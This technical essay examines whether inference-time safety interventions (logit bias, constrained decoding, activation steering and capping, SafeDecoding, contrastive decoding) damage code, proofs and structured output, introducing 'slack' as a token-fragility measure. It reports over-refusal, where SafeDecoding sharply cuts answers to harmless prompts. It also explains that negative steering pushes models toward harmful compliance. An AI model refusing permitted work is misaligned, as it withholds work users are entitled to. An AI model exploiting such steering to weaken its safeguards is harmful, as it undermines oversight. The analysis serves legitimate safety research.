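# Do inference-time safety interventions break code, proofs and structured output?

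## How the interventions work and what counts as correct

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers set most of its behaviour beforehand by training its weights. Inference-time safety interventions leave the weights unchanged and alter the numbers the model computes as it generates text, for example to make it decline a dangerous request or avoid an insecure function. They need no retraining, but they change the same computation that produces everything else the model writes, including harmless programs.

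Damage to that harmless work is easiest to detect in formal domains, where a program can check the answer. Unit tests can check code. The proof language Lean has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. JSON, a data exchange format, can be checked against a schema that fixes the fields and their types. The two questions are whether safety interventions make models fail these checks more often and, if so, whether the failures begin mainly at tokens where few choices keep the answer correct.

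### From activations to a token

Suppose a user asks for a Python function `stale(ages, limit)` that returns the ages greater than `limit`, because a maintenance script has to kill processes that have run too long. A correct answer is short:

```python
def stale(ages, limit):
    return [a for a in ages if a > limit]
```

To write each token, the model passes the prompt and the text so far through a stack of layers. Every layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers, one list per token position. The last step, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a linear layer called the language-modelling head, which maps the model's internal representation onto the vocabulary. The result is one score per possible next token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

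$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Suppose the model has just written `if a` and only three continuations matter: `>` with a logit of 4, `>=` with 3 and `<` with 0. At $T = 1$, their probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes `>` every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a little over a quarter of attempts get `>=`. Halving the temperature raises the probability of `>` to 88%, and as the temperature nears zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation on the longer text, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

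### Changing the logits

The simplest intervention adds a number to some of the logits before softmax:

$$z_i' = z_i + b_i$$

A bias of $b$ multiplies the token's odds against any unbiased token by $e^b$. In the example, a bias of +2 on `>=` raises its probability to 73%, so greedy decoding writes the wrong operator every time. According to Microsoft's API reference, values between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's likelihood of selection, while −100 bans the token and 100 makes it the only one selected.

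These biases are imprecise because they act on tokens rather than whole words. In an example on OpenAI's help page, a bias of −100 on "time" discourages the model from completing "Once upon a" with that word, but the word can still appear with different capitalization or as several smaller tokens. OpenAI also warns that biasing part of a word can affect other words that contain the same token. Safety researchers change logits to make the tokens that begin a refusal more likely, to shift a model's token choices toward those of a second, safety-trained model, and to leave a statistical watermark in generated text.

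Constrained decoding goes further and removes tokens altogether. If $A$ is the set of tokens allowed at this step, then

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad p_i' = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single numeric field called `value`. An opening brace is a valid first token, but once the model has written `{"val`, another brace is not. The software therefore compiles the schema into a grammar in advance and recomputes the allowed tokens after each new token. For safety, the same method can restrict an agent's tool calls to a declared format or block code patterns that a security rule prohibits.

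A mask doesn't change the relative odds of the tokens it allows. In the example, forbidding `<` gives `>` a probability of 73% and `>=` 27%, the same ratio as before. Both operators are legal Python at that point, so a mask built from Python's grammar alone can't favor one over the other.

### Steering the activations

Steering acts earlier, inside the layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts by averaging the activations on each set and subtracting:

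$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

If activations had only two numbers, an average of (3, 1) over harmful prompts and (1, 1) over harmless prompts would give the difference $v = (2, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation of (1, 4) gives (2, 4). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward refusing even harmless prompts, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it toward complying with harmful ones.

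Adding the vector immediately before the language-modelling head would act as a logit bias on the whole vocabulary, shifting each token's logit by $\alpha\, w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is that token's row of weights in the head (ignoring the normalisation that most models apply there). Researchers usually steer a middle layer instead, and the later layers transform the addition, so its effect on the logits depends on the context. Cheng and colleagues found that the refusal vector worked mainly through the content that attention heads copy between positions, and much less through the scores that determine which positions they copy from. Freezing every attention score at its unsteered value lowered steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families.

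The right value of $\alpha$ has to be found by experiment. In Lambert's illustration, which uses a vector for "evil", the advice becomes slightly less ethical at 0.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and its output is extreme at 2.5. Nobody has established where the useful range ends, and some research suggests that increasing $\alpha$ past a certain point weakens the effect.

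For formal output, the timing of steering matters as much as its strength. Cheng and colleagues add the vector at every prompt token and every generated token. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds it only at the last token position, at every generation step. Both methods therefore apply the refusal vector when the model chooses between `>` and `>=`, even though that choice has nothing to do with refusing.

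Activation capping is a more selective variant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took a model's average activation when it answers as its ordinary assistant self, and subtracted the average when it plays other characters, drawn from a list of 275 roles. They then intervene only when the activation has drifted too far from the assistant end:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

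If $v$ has length 1, the term $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along the axis. When that value is at or above the threshold $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the value is 2 and the threshold is 3, the formula adds one unit of $v$, which brings the activation back to the threshold. On coding requests the activation might seldom fall below the threshold, and capping would then do little. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed in their assistant range throughout simulated coding conversations, but they did not check whether the resulting programs worked.

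### What companies deploy

Constrained decoding is an ordinary commercial product, and developers buy it mostly for reliability. When OpenAI launched it in August 2024, the company's newest model scored 93% on OpenAI's own benchmark of complex schemas with training alone, and 100% with constrained decoding added. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects. Anthropic's version entered public beta in November 2025 and became generally available in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (Anthropic, 2025). It now covers all Claude models.

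Logit bias is also available commercially, though less widely. OpenAI offers it for some models in its Chat Completions interface. Microsoft's documentation from the time of o3 and o4-mini listed it as unsupported on reasoning models.

Steering is still a research technique. In January 2026 Lu and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, called putting activation capping into production an open challenge, and no lab appears to have announced a deployment since. In November 2026 Lambert still described training as the core method labs use to shape a model's character and placed steering vectors in early research. The closest thing to a product may be Steer, a platform for experimenting with model behaviour from the finance-software company Ramp. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* presents it as production-ready, but safety is not its purpose.

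Labs use activations in live systems, but they read them rather than change them. Systems running at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include probes, which are small classifiers that check the activations for signs of a jailbreak, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. A probe doesn't change the logits, so it cannot introduce an error into code, such as turning `>` into `>=`. The user may still get no answer if the system blocks what the probe flags.

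Researchers can observe constrained decoding in the strongest commercial models, but they study steering mainly in open-weight models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the frontier.

### Validity, correctness and four ways to fail

An output is valid if it conforms to the relevant grammar, schema or type rules. It is correct if it passes the full check, such as every unit test, the proof checker or an exact match of values. For the function above, one test might require `stale([5, 12, 10], 10)` to return `[12]`. An attempt can miss that in four ways:

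- The model refuses. It reads "kill" as a sign of violence and replies that it can't help.
- The output never ends. The model writes the first line of the function and then repeats a comment until it reaches the token limit.
- The output is malformed. It lacks the closing bracket, and Python cannot parse it.
- The output is valid and wrong. The model writes `>=`, the program runs, and the test gets `[12, 10]`.

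The same failures can occur in commercial structured output despite a grammar mask, or because of one. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the result may not match it. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, a model without an explicit instruction to write JSON can produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it hits the token limit. Whitespace is legal JSON, so the constraint does not prevent this. Output can also be malformed, because Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values drawn from a fixed list, so a returned value may not exactly match any permitted one. The most common warnings concern wrong values in valid JSON. For example, OpenAI notes that a model may invent content to fill a schema when the input is unrelated to it.

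The categories overlap when a program hits the token limit, because the truncated program usually fails to parse as well. An experimenter who looks only at the parser's error will record a syntax problem when the real fault was that the model got stuck in a loop. It is better to check for refusal first, then truncation, then validity, and to run the tests last.

The standard summary score for code is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task passes all its tests, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Researchers estimate it by generating one answer per task, or several, and taking the share that pass. The alignment tax is the ability lost as the price of making a model safer. People use the term for training as well, but for an inference-time intervention on code it has a direct measure:

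$$\text{tax} = \text{pass@1}_{\text{without}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{with}}$$

The measured tax depends on how the model picks its tokens. If the rest of the function is always correct and a bias of only 0.5 is added to `>=`, greedy decoding still writes `>`, so the tax is zero. Under sampling, the same bias lowers the chance of a correct program from 72% to 62%. Measuring the tax under greedy decoding can therefore miss a drop in correctness that affects users who sample.

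The score also combines all four failures into one number. If refusal steering lowers pass@1 by ten points and every lost answer is a refusal, the intervention is too broad, but it may not have affected the operators and brackets in the remaining programs. If the lost answers are instead programs that run but return wrong results, the intervention has damaged the code itself. Only this second kind of loss helps show whether the damage is concentrated in tokens with few correct alternatives.

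### Why prose benchmarks leave the question open

In another of OpenAI's logit-bias examples, the model has to finish the sentence "To make soup, you'll need a" with a strong bias against "pot". It might write "saucepan" instead, which works just as well. Most prose allows such substitutions, so a grader who compares fluency or helpfulness would be right to see no loss. In code, however, `>` and `>=` are not interchangeable, because they give different results when the two values are equal.

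General benchmarks also tolerate some changes in a model's output, even when their scoring is strict. Lu and colleagues tested capping on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GSM8k (school mathematics) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). GSM8k, from which they sampled 1,000 problems, is the closest of these to a formal domain, but only the final answer is scored. A model can reword every line of its working and still be marked correct if the arithmetic holds. In contrast, a program has to be right in nearly every line that runs, and Lean checks each step of a proof. Unchanged scores on these four benchmarks are therefore good evidence that an intervention has not made a model worse in general, but weak evidence that it has not made the model's code worse.

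## Slack, entropy and margin: what makes a token fragile

The `>` in `stale` is harder to replace than the name of the loop variable, which could have been `age` instead of `a` without failing any test. To find where an intervention causes errors, researchers need a measure that distinguishes these two tokens. The entropy of the model's next-token distribution isn't enough, because it may be high for both.

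### Counting the alternatives that still work

Slack is the number of plausible next tokens that leave the model about as likely to finish correctly. To measure it, stop the model partway through an answer and list the plausible next tokens. Force one of them, let the model finish the answer many times, run the tests and record the share of completions that pass. Then do the same for each of the others. If $C$ is the set of plausible tokens and $V(w)$ is the pass rate after forcing token $w$, then

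$$\text{slack} = \#\{\, w \in C : V(w) \ge \max_{u \in C} V(u) - \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance such as 0.1. Suppose that after `if a` the pass rates are 0.98 for `>`, 0.03 for `>=` and 0 for `<`. Only `>` is within 0.1 of the best, so the slack is 1, the lowest possible value. Right after `return [`, where the model first names the loop variable, `a`, `age` and `x` might all have pass rates near 0.98, and the slack would be 3.

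*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure on GPT-3.5. At each position, they forced every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 completions and compared the final answers. This tests whether the answer changes, whereas slack depends on whether it stays right. In one of their school maths problems, the most common answer switched from 3,528 dollars to 504 dollars depending on whether the model opened a bracket. The correct answer was 21, so the most common answer was wrong either way.

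Almost no Python token would be fragile under a simpler definition that calls a token harmless whenever some correct program can follow it. After `if a >=`, the model could write `limit and a != limit`, and the function would be right. Even after writing an entirely wrong function, it could define `stale` again lower down, and Python would use the second version. But a model that has just written `>=` is unlikely to do either.

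*Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a less contrived example. After `import numpy as`, the next token is almost certain to be `np`. Any other short name is legal there, and the program would run if it used that name consistently. But a model trained on many programs that use `np` may well still write `np` a few lines later, and then the program crashes.

Slack depends on the model as well as the text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for single tokens that sharply change the chance of solving a problem. Many of the harmful tokens were correct in themselves but led toward a method that worked less well for that model. A stronger model might have succeeded with the same method.

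Slack also depends on the choice of $C$. A 5% cutoff suits a study of unmodified models, but at a closing bracket it would leave only one candidate, making the slack 1. An intervention can also promote tokens from far below 5%. Using a fixed number of top-ranked candidates is safer. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the ten most probable tokens as replacements for tokens that had spoiled a maths solution. Whatever the cutoff, slack is informative only when the model has a fair chance of success, because if every pass rate is close to zero, every token counts as "near the best".

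Measuring a token's fragility accurately takes many completions. With 30 completions per token, a pass rate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.09, which is too large to distinguish a harmless substitute from one that lowers the pass rate by 0.1. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 1,000 completions per alternative from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering multiple-choice questions. The curves, which are jagged with small samples, became smooth except for sudden changes at a few tokens, so much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens had been noise. Each token needs about 200 completions for a gap of 0.1 between two pass rates near 0.5 to reach two standard errors. Testing ten candidates at each of 200 positions would then take 400,000 completions for one short program.

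### Entropy and margin

Entropy and margin cost almost nothing, since the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The margin is the difference between the logits of the two most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, it equals $\ln(p_1/p_2)$. After `if a`, with logits of 4, 3 and 0, the entropy is 0.64 and the margin is 1. *TokenScope* (2026) presents a tool that shows the entropy and confidence margin for each token of generated code. Users can also replace a token and continue generating from there, which amounts to measuring slack with a single completion.

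Neither quantity refers to correctness, and it is easy to find tokens where they part ways with slack:

- The closing bracket in `[a for a in ages if a > limit]` has low entropy, a wide margin and low slack. If the model writes `)` there, no continuation will parse. *EARL* (2025), a study of hardware-description code, found entropy near zero for closing keywords such as `end` and `endmodule` and for numbers, and higher values for `if` and `begin`.
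- The choice between `<` and `<=` in a loop condition can have high entropy, a narrow margin and low slack. The wrong choice makes the loop run once too often or once too few.
- A variable's first name has high entropy, a narrow margin and high slack. Every later use of the variable has low slack, because `a` no longer works once the model has chosen `age`.
- In Lean, slack can change within the name of a lemma. To prove that $a + b = b + a$ for natural numbers, the model can cite `Nat.add_comm` or call an automated tactic such as `omega`, so the first token has some slack. After `Nat.add_` there is much less. The ending `assoc` gives a real lemma that proves something else, and an invented ending gives an error. A model that has seen little Lean may be very uncertain at exactly that point.
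- A word in a comment usually has high entropy and high slack, since Python ignores comments. But the model doesn't ignore them. If it writes "keep ages at or above the limit", `>=` becomes more likely on the next line.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) used the five highest token entropies in each program to predict whether it would pass its tests. For Qwen3-14B, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.716 using code tokens and 0.375 using comment tokens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Programs with higher entropy in their comments were, if anything, more likely to be correct.

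### What a bias of 2 does

The margin determines how hard an intervention must push to change a greedy choice. Suppose it adds 2 to the logit of every token except the right one, which is the worst case for a bias of that size. If the right token had probability $p$, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{2}}$$

and $e^2$ is about 7.4. A token at 0.999 leaves 0.001 for all its rivals together, so its margin is at least $\ln 999$, or 6.9. A push of 2 can't close that gap, and greedy decoding writes the same token as before. Now take a token at 0.6 with a single rival at 0.4. Its margin is only 0.4, the bias cuts its probability to 0.17, and greedy decoding writes the rival. With one rival, the choice flips whenever the right token started below 88%.

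Under sampling, the confident tokens also become less reliable. The token at 0.999 falls only to 0.9927, but if a program contains 200 such tokens and none has an acceptable substitute, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 82% to 23%. That is 28% of its original value, the same proportional drop as at the single contested token.

Lowering the temperature changes this balance. At a temperature of 0.5, if each token has one rival, the 200 confident tokens would keep a 99% chance under the same bias, while the contested token would fall to 4%. The sampling method therefore affects whether the damage comes from a few uncertain operators or from a long run of brackets and names.

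Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, argued that adding a constant to some logits has little effect on near-certain tokens and mainly affects those where the model has many good choices. This is true of individual tokens and of greedy decoding. The calculation shows how the claim can fail over long stretches of low-slack text under sampling, though a watermark boosts only part of the vocabulary, so it does less harm than this worst case.

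Both example tokens are realistic. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy over more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which corresponds to a first choice with a probability of roughly 0.999 or higher. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is almost exactly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

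Code seems to have a similar mix. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports that small open models gave the tokens in their own correct answers to coding problems an average probability of 0.91 to 0.93. A 200-token program could average 0.92 with 160 tokens at 0.999 and 40 at about 0.6. If each of the 40 uncertain tokens had only one acceptable choice, the model would get them all right about once in 750 million attempts. Since these models write correct programs, most of their uncertain tokens must have slack.

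### Which tokens decide the outcome

The published experiment closest to a slack measurement is in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025). They took school maths problems that five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters had solved correctly. They replaced each token of a solution with the model's second choice, then with its third, and let the model finish greedily each time. They called a token critical if both replacements led to a wrong answer.

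Only 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model. Numbers made up over 80% of the critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and over half in Llama 3.1 8B. Average entropy was similar for critical tokens and the rest, so it would not have been a useful way to identify them. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.196 for critical tokens and 0.211 for the rest, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 1.705 for critical tokens and 1.671 for the rest.

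Fine-tuned only on critical tokens, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% over eleven maths benchmarks, compared with 55.4% when it was fine-tuned on the same share of tokens chosen for high entropy. Ruan and colleagues ran one greedy completion per replacement, so they could not detect replacements that only partly lower the pass rate. They also scored only the final answer, so their percentages are a poor guide to code. Nobody appears to have published the same test on code, scored with unit tests.

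High entropy does mark the points where a solution could take another route. Wang and colleagues found that the most uncertain tokens, which they called forking tokens, were words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the least uncertain were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. When they trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, it scored 11 points higher on the AIME 2025 competition than when they trained it on all tokens.

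In the temperature experiment, raising the temperature only on forking tokens gave far better results than raising it only on the other tokens, where the model was confident. Raising it on those confident tokens could make the model write nonsense. A higher temperature shrinks every margin, so this was a crude inference-time intervention. It often did little harm at forking tokens, presumably because more than one route led to the answer.

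*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) started from 200 wrong maths solutions by Llama 3 8B and ran 64 completions from every token to find the one after which the model never recovered. Banning that token and letting the model choose another raised its success rate from zero to about 30%. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) used a different method to find such tokens, and replacing them improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens did, so a fresh start alone doesn't explain the gain. The decisive token differed from the error that annotators had marked in 65% of the school problems and 87% of the harder ones. The first visibly wrong token in a failed program may therefore not be the one that caused the failure.

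Ko and colleagues extended this to 1,610 solutions by seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They flagged 709 "cliff tokens", where the estimated success rate dropped by at least 18 percentage points. Cliffs were more common where sampling picked a token other than the model's first choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, tokens picked this way at uncertain positions made up 4.8% of all tokens but 52.8% of cliff tokens.

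Many cliffs, including 48% of those in Qwen3-8B, were classed as "deterministic", meaning that the model had given the token more than 99% probability. The success rate before a token is the average of the success rates after each possible token, weighted by probability. Writing a token with 99% probability can therefore lower the success rate by at most one point. A measured drop of 18 points at such a token is probably sampling noise, which is bound to appear when testing every token of 1,610 solutions.

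By the same arithmetic, a near-certain correct token never looks decisive in an unmodified model, however fragile it is, because the model almost never writes anything else. Studies of a model's ordinary choices will therefore miss the closing bracket. Researchers have to force a replacement to find it, as Ruan and colleagues did.

There is less evidence from code itself, and it is mixed. *AdaDec* (2025) found that when entropy is higher, the model tends to rank the reference solution's token lower. That could mean the model is about to make a mistake, or only that it prefers another variable name. *Code Is More Than Text* found that uncertainty over code tokens helps predict correctness. But *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which predicted correctness from the model's activations, did better with activations from low-entropy tokens than from high-entropy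 tokens. It suggests that many high-entropy tokens reflect ambiguous but harmless decisions. None of these studies forced the model to use alternative tokens and then ran the tests, so they don't show how much slack a typical program has.

### The low-slack hypothesis in four premises

The low-slack hypothesis claims that the correctness cost of an intervention falls mostly on low-slack tokens. Slack makes this claim exact. Let $p_w$ be the probability of token $w$ without the intervention and $p'_w$ its probability with it. The cost of changing the choice at one position is

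$$\text{cost} = \sum_w (p_w - p'_w)\, V(w)$$

where $V(w)$ is still the pass rate when the unmodified model finishes the answer. If every possible token has the same pass rate, the cost is zero however much the intervention reshuffles them. After `if a`, with the pass rates assumed above, a bias of 2 on `>=` costs 43 points. Adding up these costs along each answer that the modified model writes, and averaging over answers, gives exactly the alignment tax. The hypothesis is that positions with little slack contribute most of that sum.

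For this to happen, four things must be true:

1. Formal output contains many low-slack tokens. A single wrong operator can certainly break a program, but programmers can also write the same function in many ways. In the maths experiment, roughly nine tokens in ten had a substitute that worked. If code is similar, an intervention has fewer places to do harm than the strictness of a compiler suggests.

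2. The intervention acts on those tokens. A bias toward "Sorry" does nothing to the odds between `>` and `>=`, and "Sorry" is rarely a serious rival in the middle of an expression. Steering at every token does reach the operators, but it may shift both logits by about the same amount. What counts is the difference between the push on the wrong token and the push on the right one.

3. That push exceeds the margin. Many low-slack tokens are also near-certain, so a moderate push leaves the greedy choice alone. Under sampling this premise can be weaker, because small changes accumulate over many tokens. For steering, the size of the push is itself hard to predict. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model and checked their results on eleven language models. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises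 to a peak and then falls, and the position of the peak depends on the context. The same strength could flip one operator and spare another.

4. Nothing repairs the error. In the data from Ko and colleagues, 32.4% of solutions with at least one cliff token still ended with the right answer. In one of them the success rate had fallen to 16%, then recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Slack already allows for repairs of this kind, because the pass rates come from complete answers. It doesn't allow for a checker that reports the error and lets the model try again. Nor does it reveal whether a steered model is as good at catching its own mistakes as an unsteered one.

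The objection about margins is the most serious for greedy decoding, because the model's choice is often hardest to change at tokens that have no substitute. The hypothesis then depends on tokens that have no substitute but do have a close competitor, such as `<` when the model might also choose `<=`. The calculation from average token probabilities suggests that these are a minority of the uncertain tokens, but one wrong operator is enough to break a program.

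### Two rival accounts

An intervention could also lower pass rates by degrading the whole computation. A steered model might lose the instruction that `stale` should return only ages greater than the limit, and give `>=` a probability near 1. The error would appear at a low-slack token, but the damage would have occurred while the model was processing the prompt, so switching off the steering only at the operator would not help. Cheng and colleagues found that a refusal vector works mainly through the content that attention copies between positions, which makes this account plausible for steering. It is much less plausible for a logit bias, which doesn't edit the activations and can affect later tokens only through the text it has already changed.

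Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations by suspending an intervention only at low-slack tokens. If most of the lost correctness comes back, the local pushes caused the loss. If little comes back, the low-slack tokens were only where the damage became visible.

The other rival explanation is that the loss is an artefact of the experiment. A steered model might put a sentence of explanation before its program, and a script that expects only code would then record a failure even though the program is correct. The prompt format may also work less well for the modified model than for the original.

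Excessive steering strength can itself degrade a model's output. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, next-token probabilities collapse onto a few tokens as steering strength grows without limit. A language model in that state fails at prose as well as code. They also cite earlier work in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving pretraining compute. A drop in pass@1 at such a strength therefore supports the low-slack hypothesis only if the drop also appears at strengths that leave ordinary prose intact.

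## Adding a bias to logits: refusal tokens, safety experts and watermarks

The third premise of the low-slack hypothesis is that the push exceeds the margin. This is easiest to check for methods that change logits, because the developer chooses the size of the push. Some of these methods change only the first few tokens of an answer and others change every token, so the risk to a program differs greatly between the two groups.

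### Raising the probability of a refusal

The simplest way to make a model refuse more often is to put a positive bias on tokens that begin a refusal. This is practical because most refusals begin in much the same way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, and 87 of the replies began "I'm sorry, but I".

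Suppose a user asks for the `stale` function, and the word "kill" in the request gives "Sorry" a 2% chance of being the first token. Adding a bias of 5 to the logit for "Sorry" multiplies its odds by 148, which raises the chance to 75%. If the developer leaves the bias on after the opening, it has almost no effect. After `if a`, the chance that "Sorry" comes next might be one in a billion, and the same bias raises it to about one in seven million.

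The other tokens in a refusal are riskier to bias. "I'm not able to help" contains `not`, which is also a Python operator. Biasing every token of that phrase throughout the answer could turn `if a > limit` into `if not a > limit`. Biasing only "sorry", or switching the bias off after the opening, avoids the problem.

A constant bias doesn't have to harm formal work, though. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one bias for each token in the vocabulary, using correct answers as the reward, and added the same biases at every step. Their work had no safety aim. On 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.3% to 33.1% correct. The biases mostly favoured layout, mathematical delimiters, digits and a string that ends the answer. Answers the grader couldn't extract counted as wrong,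 so part of the gain may come from tidier formatting. When they instead trained the biases to shorten answers, the stronger settings eventually made the model stop too soon and get more problems wrong.

In their analysis, the ideal adjustment to a token's logit depends on everything the model has written so far, so a fixed bias matches it only if the adjustment is the same in every context. The adjustment may be nearly constant for a token that ends an answer, but it can't be for `>`, which is right in one condition and wrong in the next.

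### SafeDecoding and the first two tokens

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, adds a safety expert: a copy of the model with extra training to refuse harmful requests. For each of the first few tokens, it combines the probabilities of the two models:

$$p_i' = p_i + \alpha\,(e_i - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the original model's probability for token $i$ and $e_i$ is the expert's. The formula works on probabilities rather than logits, but it reweights tokens in a similar way. In the standard settings, $\alpha$ is 3 and the method stops after two tokens, so the original model generates the rest alone.

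Suppose the original model gives 85% to an opening that leads to code and 10% to "Sorry", while the expert gives them 60% and 35%. Both models give the code opening the higher probability, but the formula gives "Sorry" a score of 0.10 + 3 × 0.25 = 0.85 and the code opening only 0.10. SafeDecoding then takes the top token, so the user gets a refusal every time.

Howard and colleagues measured how often harmless requests meet this fate. They ran SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2, using three safety benchmarks:

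| Benchmark | Harmful prompts refused: without / with SafeDecoding | Harmless prompts answered: without / with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86.3% / 99.7% | 88.1% / 33.9% |
| XSTest | 91.3% / 98.1% | 88.5% / 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.9% / 93.4% | 93.0% / 70.9% |

The problem is probably smaller for ordinary users than these figures suggest. The harmless prompts in such benchmarks are written to resemble harmful ones. XSTest, for example, has a question about killing a Python process. The only compatible safety expert was also an adapter for Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, so the two models' predictions may have differed more than they should have.

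None of these experiments tested generated code. Howard and colleagues used only safety prompts. Xu and colleagues checked helpfulness on MT-Bench and Just-Eval, where a language model grades the answers. MT-Bench includes some coding and maths questions, but the grader doesn't run any tests, so SafeDecoding's effect on pass@1 can only be inferred.

### Why a push at the opening causes refusals

The inference is fairly safe for syntax, because once SafeDecoding has stopped, the original model computes the logits for every operator and bracket. Those logits depend on the opening, but a program can follow `def`, "Here is" or a code fence equally well. But if the opening is "I'm sorry", the model will almost certainly refuse.

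Two findings from Howard and colleagues support this. First, a simple classifier that read the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 on all seven models they tested, so most of the information about whether a model will refuse is present before it writes anything. Second, only 31 of 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding began by complying and declined later, so a method that changes the opening of a response intervenes where nearly all refusals start.

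The exception is output that must start with a particular token, such as an opening brace when an application expects bare JSON. If a safety expert made the model start with "Here is" instead, the output would be invalid even if every value after it were right.

False refusals of this kind don't fit the low-slack hypothesis. The first token of a free-form answer has plenty of slack, since many openings lead to a correct program. The method causes the loss by moving probability from all of these openings to the opening of a refusal.

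Models refuse less reliably at high temperatures. Howard and colleagues' refusal-gated decoding addresses this without changing any logits. The model starts a greedy answer, and after each token the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the text matches none of them, the software discards it and samples a new answer as usual. If the greedy answer is a refusal, the user gets that refusal.

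At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over the seven models. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models didn't refuse greedily still went to ordinary sampling, with a typical delay of 2% to 4%. Howard and colleagues didn't test code or mathematics here either, but that matters less for this method because, when the greedy answer isn't a refusal, the output has exactly the same distribution as the unmodified model's. The alignment tax on that request is therefore zero by construction.

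If the model refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding, refusal-gated decoding gives the same refusal every time, whereas ordinary sampling might answer on a second try. On harmless prompts, refusal-gated decoding's answer rate was 0.2 to 8.1 points lower than that of direct sampling, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Contrastive decoding changes every token

Contrastive decoding starts from a model that behaves badly and pushes away from it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, ran a pilot study of the simplest version:

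$$z_i' = z_i - \alpha\, u_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the safe model's logit and $u_i$ is the unsafe model's. The safe model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the unsafe model was an "uncensored" version of it with a system prompt designed to bring out harmful answers. Unlike in SafeDecoding, the subtraction continues to the end of the answer.

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. On responses that needed no intervention, the quality score fell from 64.5 to almost zero. This score is the percentage of comparisons that responses won against GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

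The formula may explain why the collapse was so complete. On harmless text the two models should mostly agree. Where they agree exactly, $u_i = z_i$ and the new logit is $(1-\alpha)z_i$, which is the same as raising the temperature to $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the temperature is 2. At $\alpha = 1$ every logit is zero, and the model would choose uniformly at random from its whole vocabulary. Some of the improvement in safety may come from this randomness, since random words are rarely harmful.

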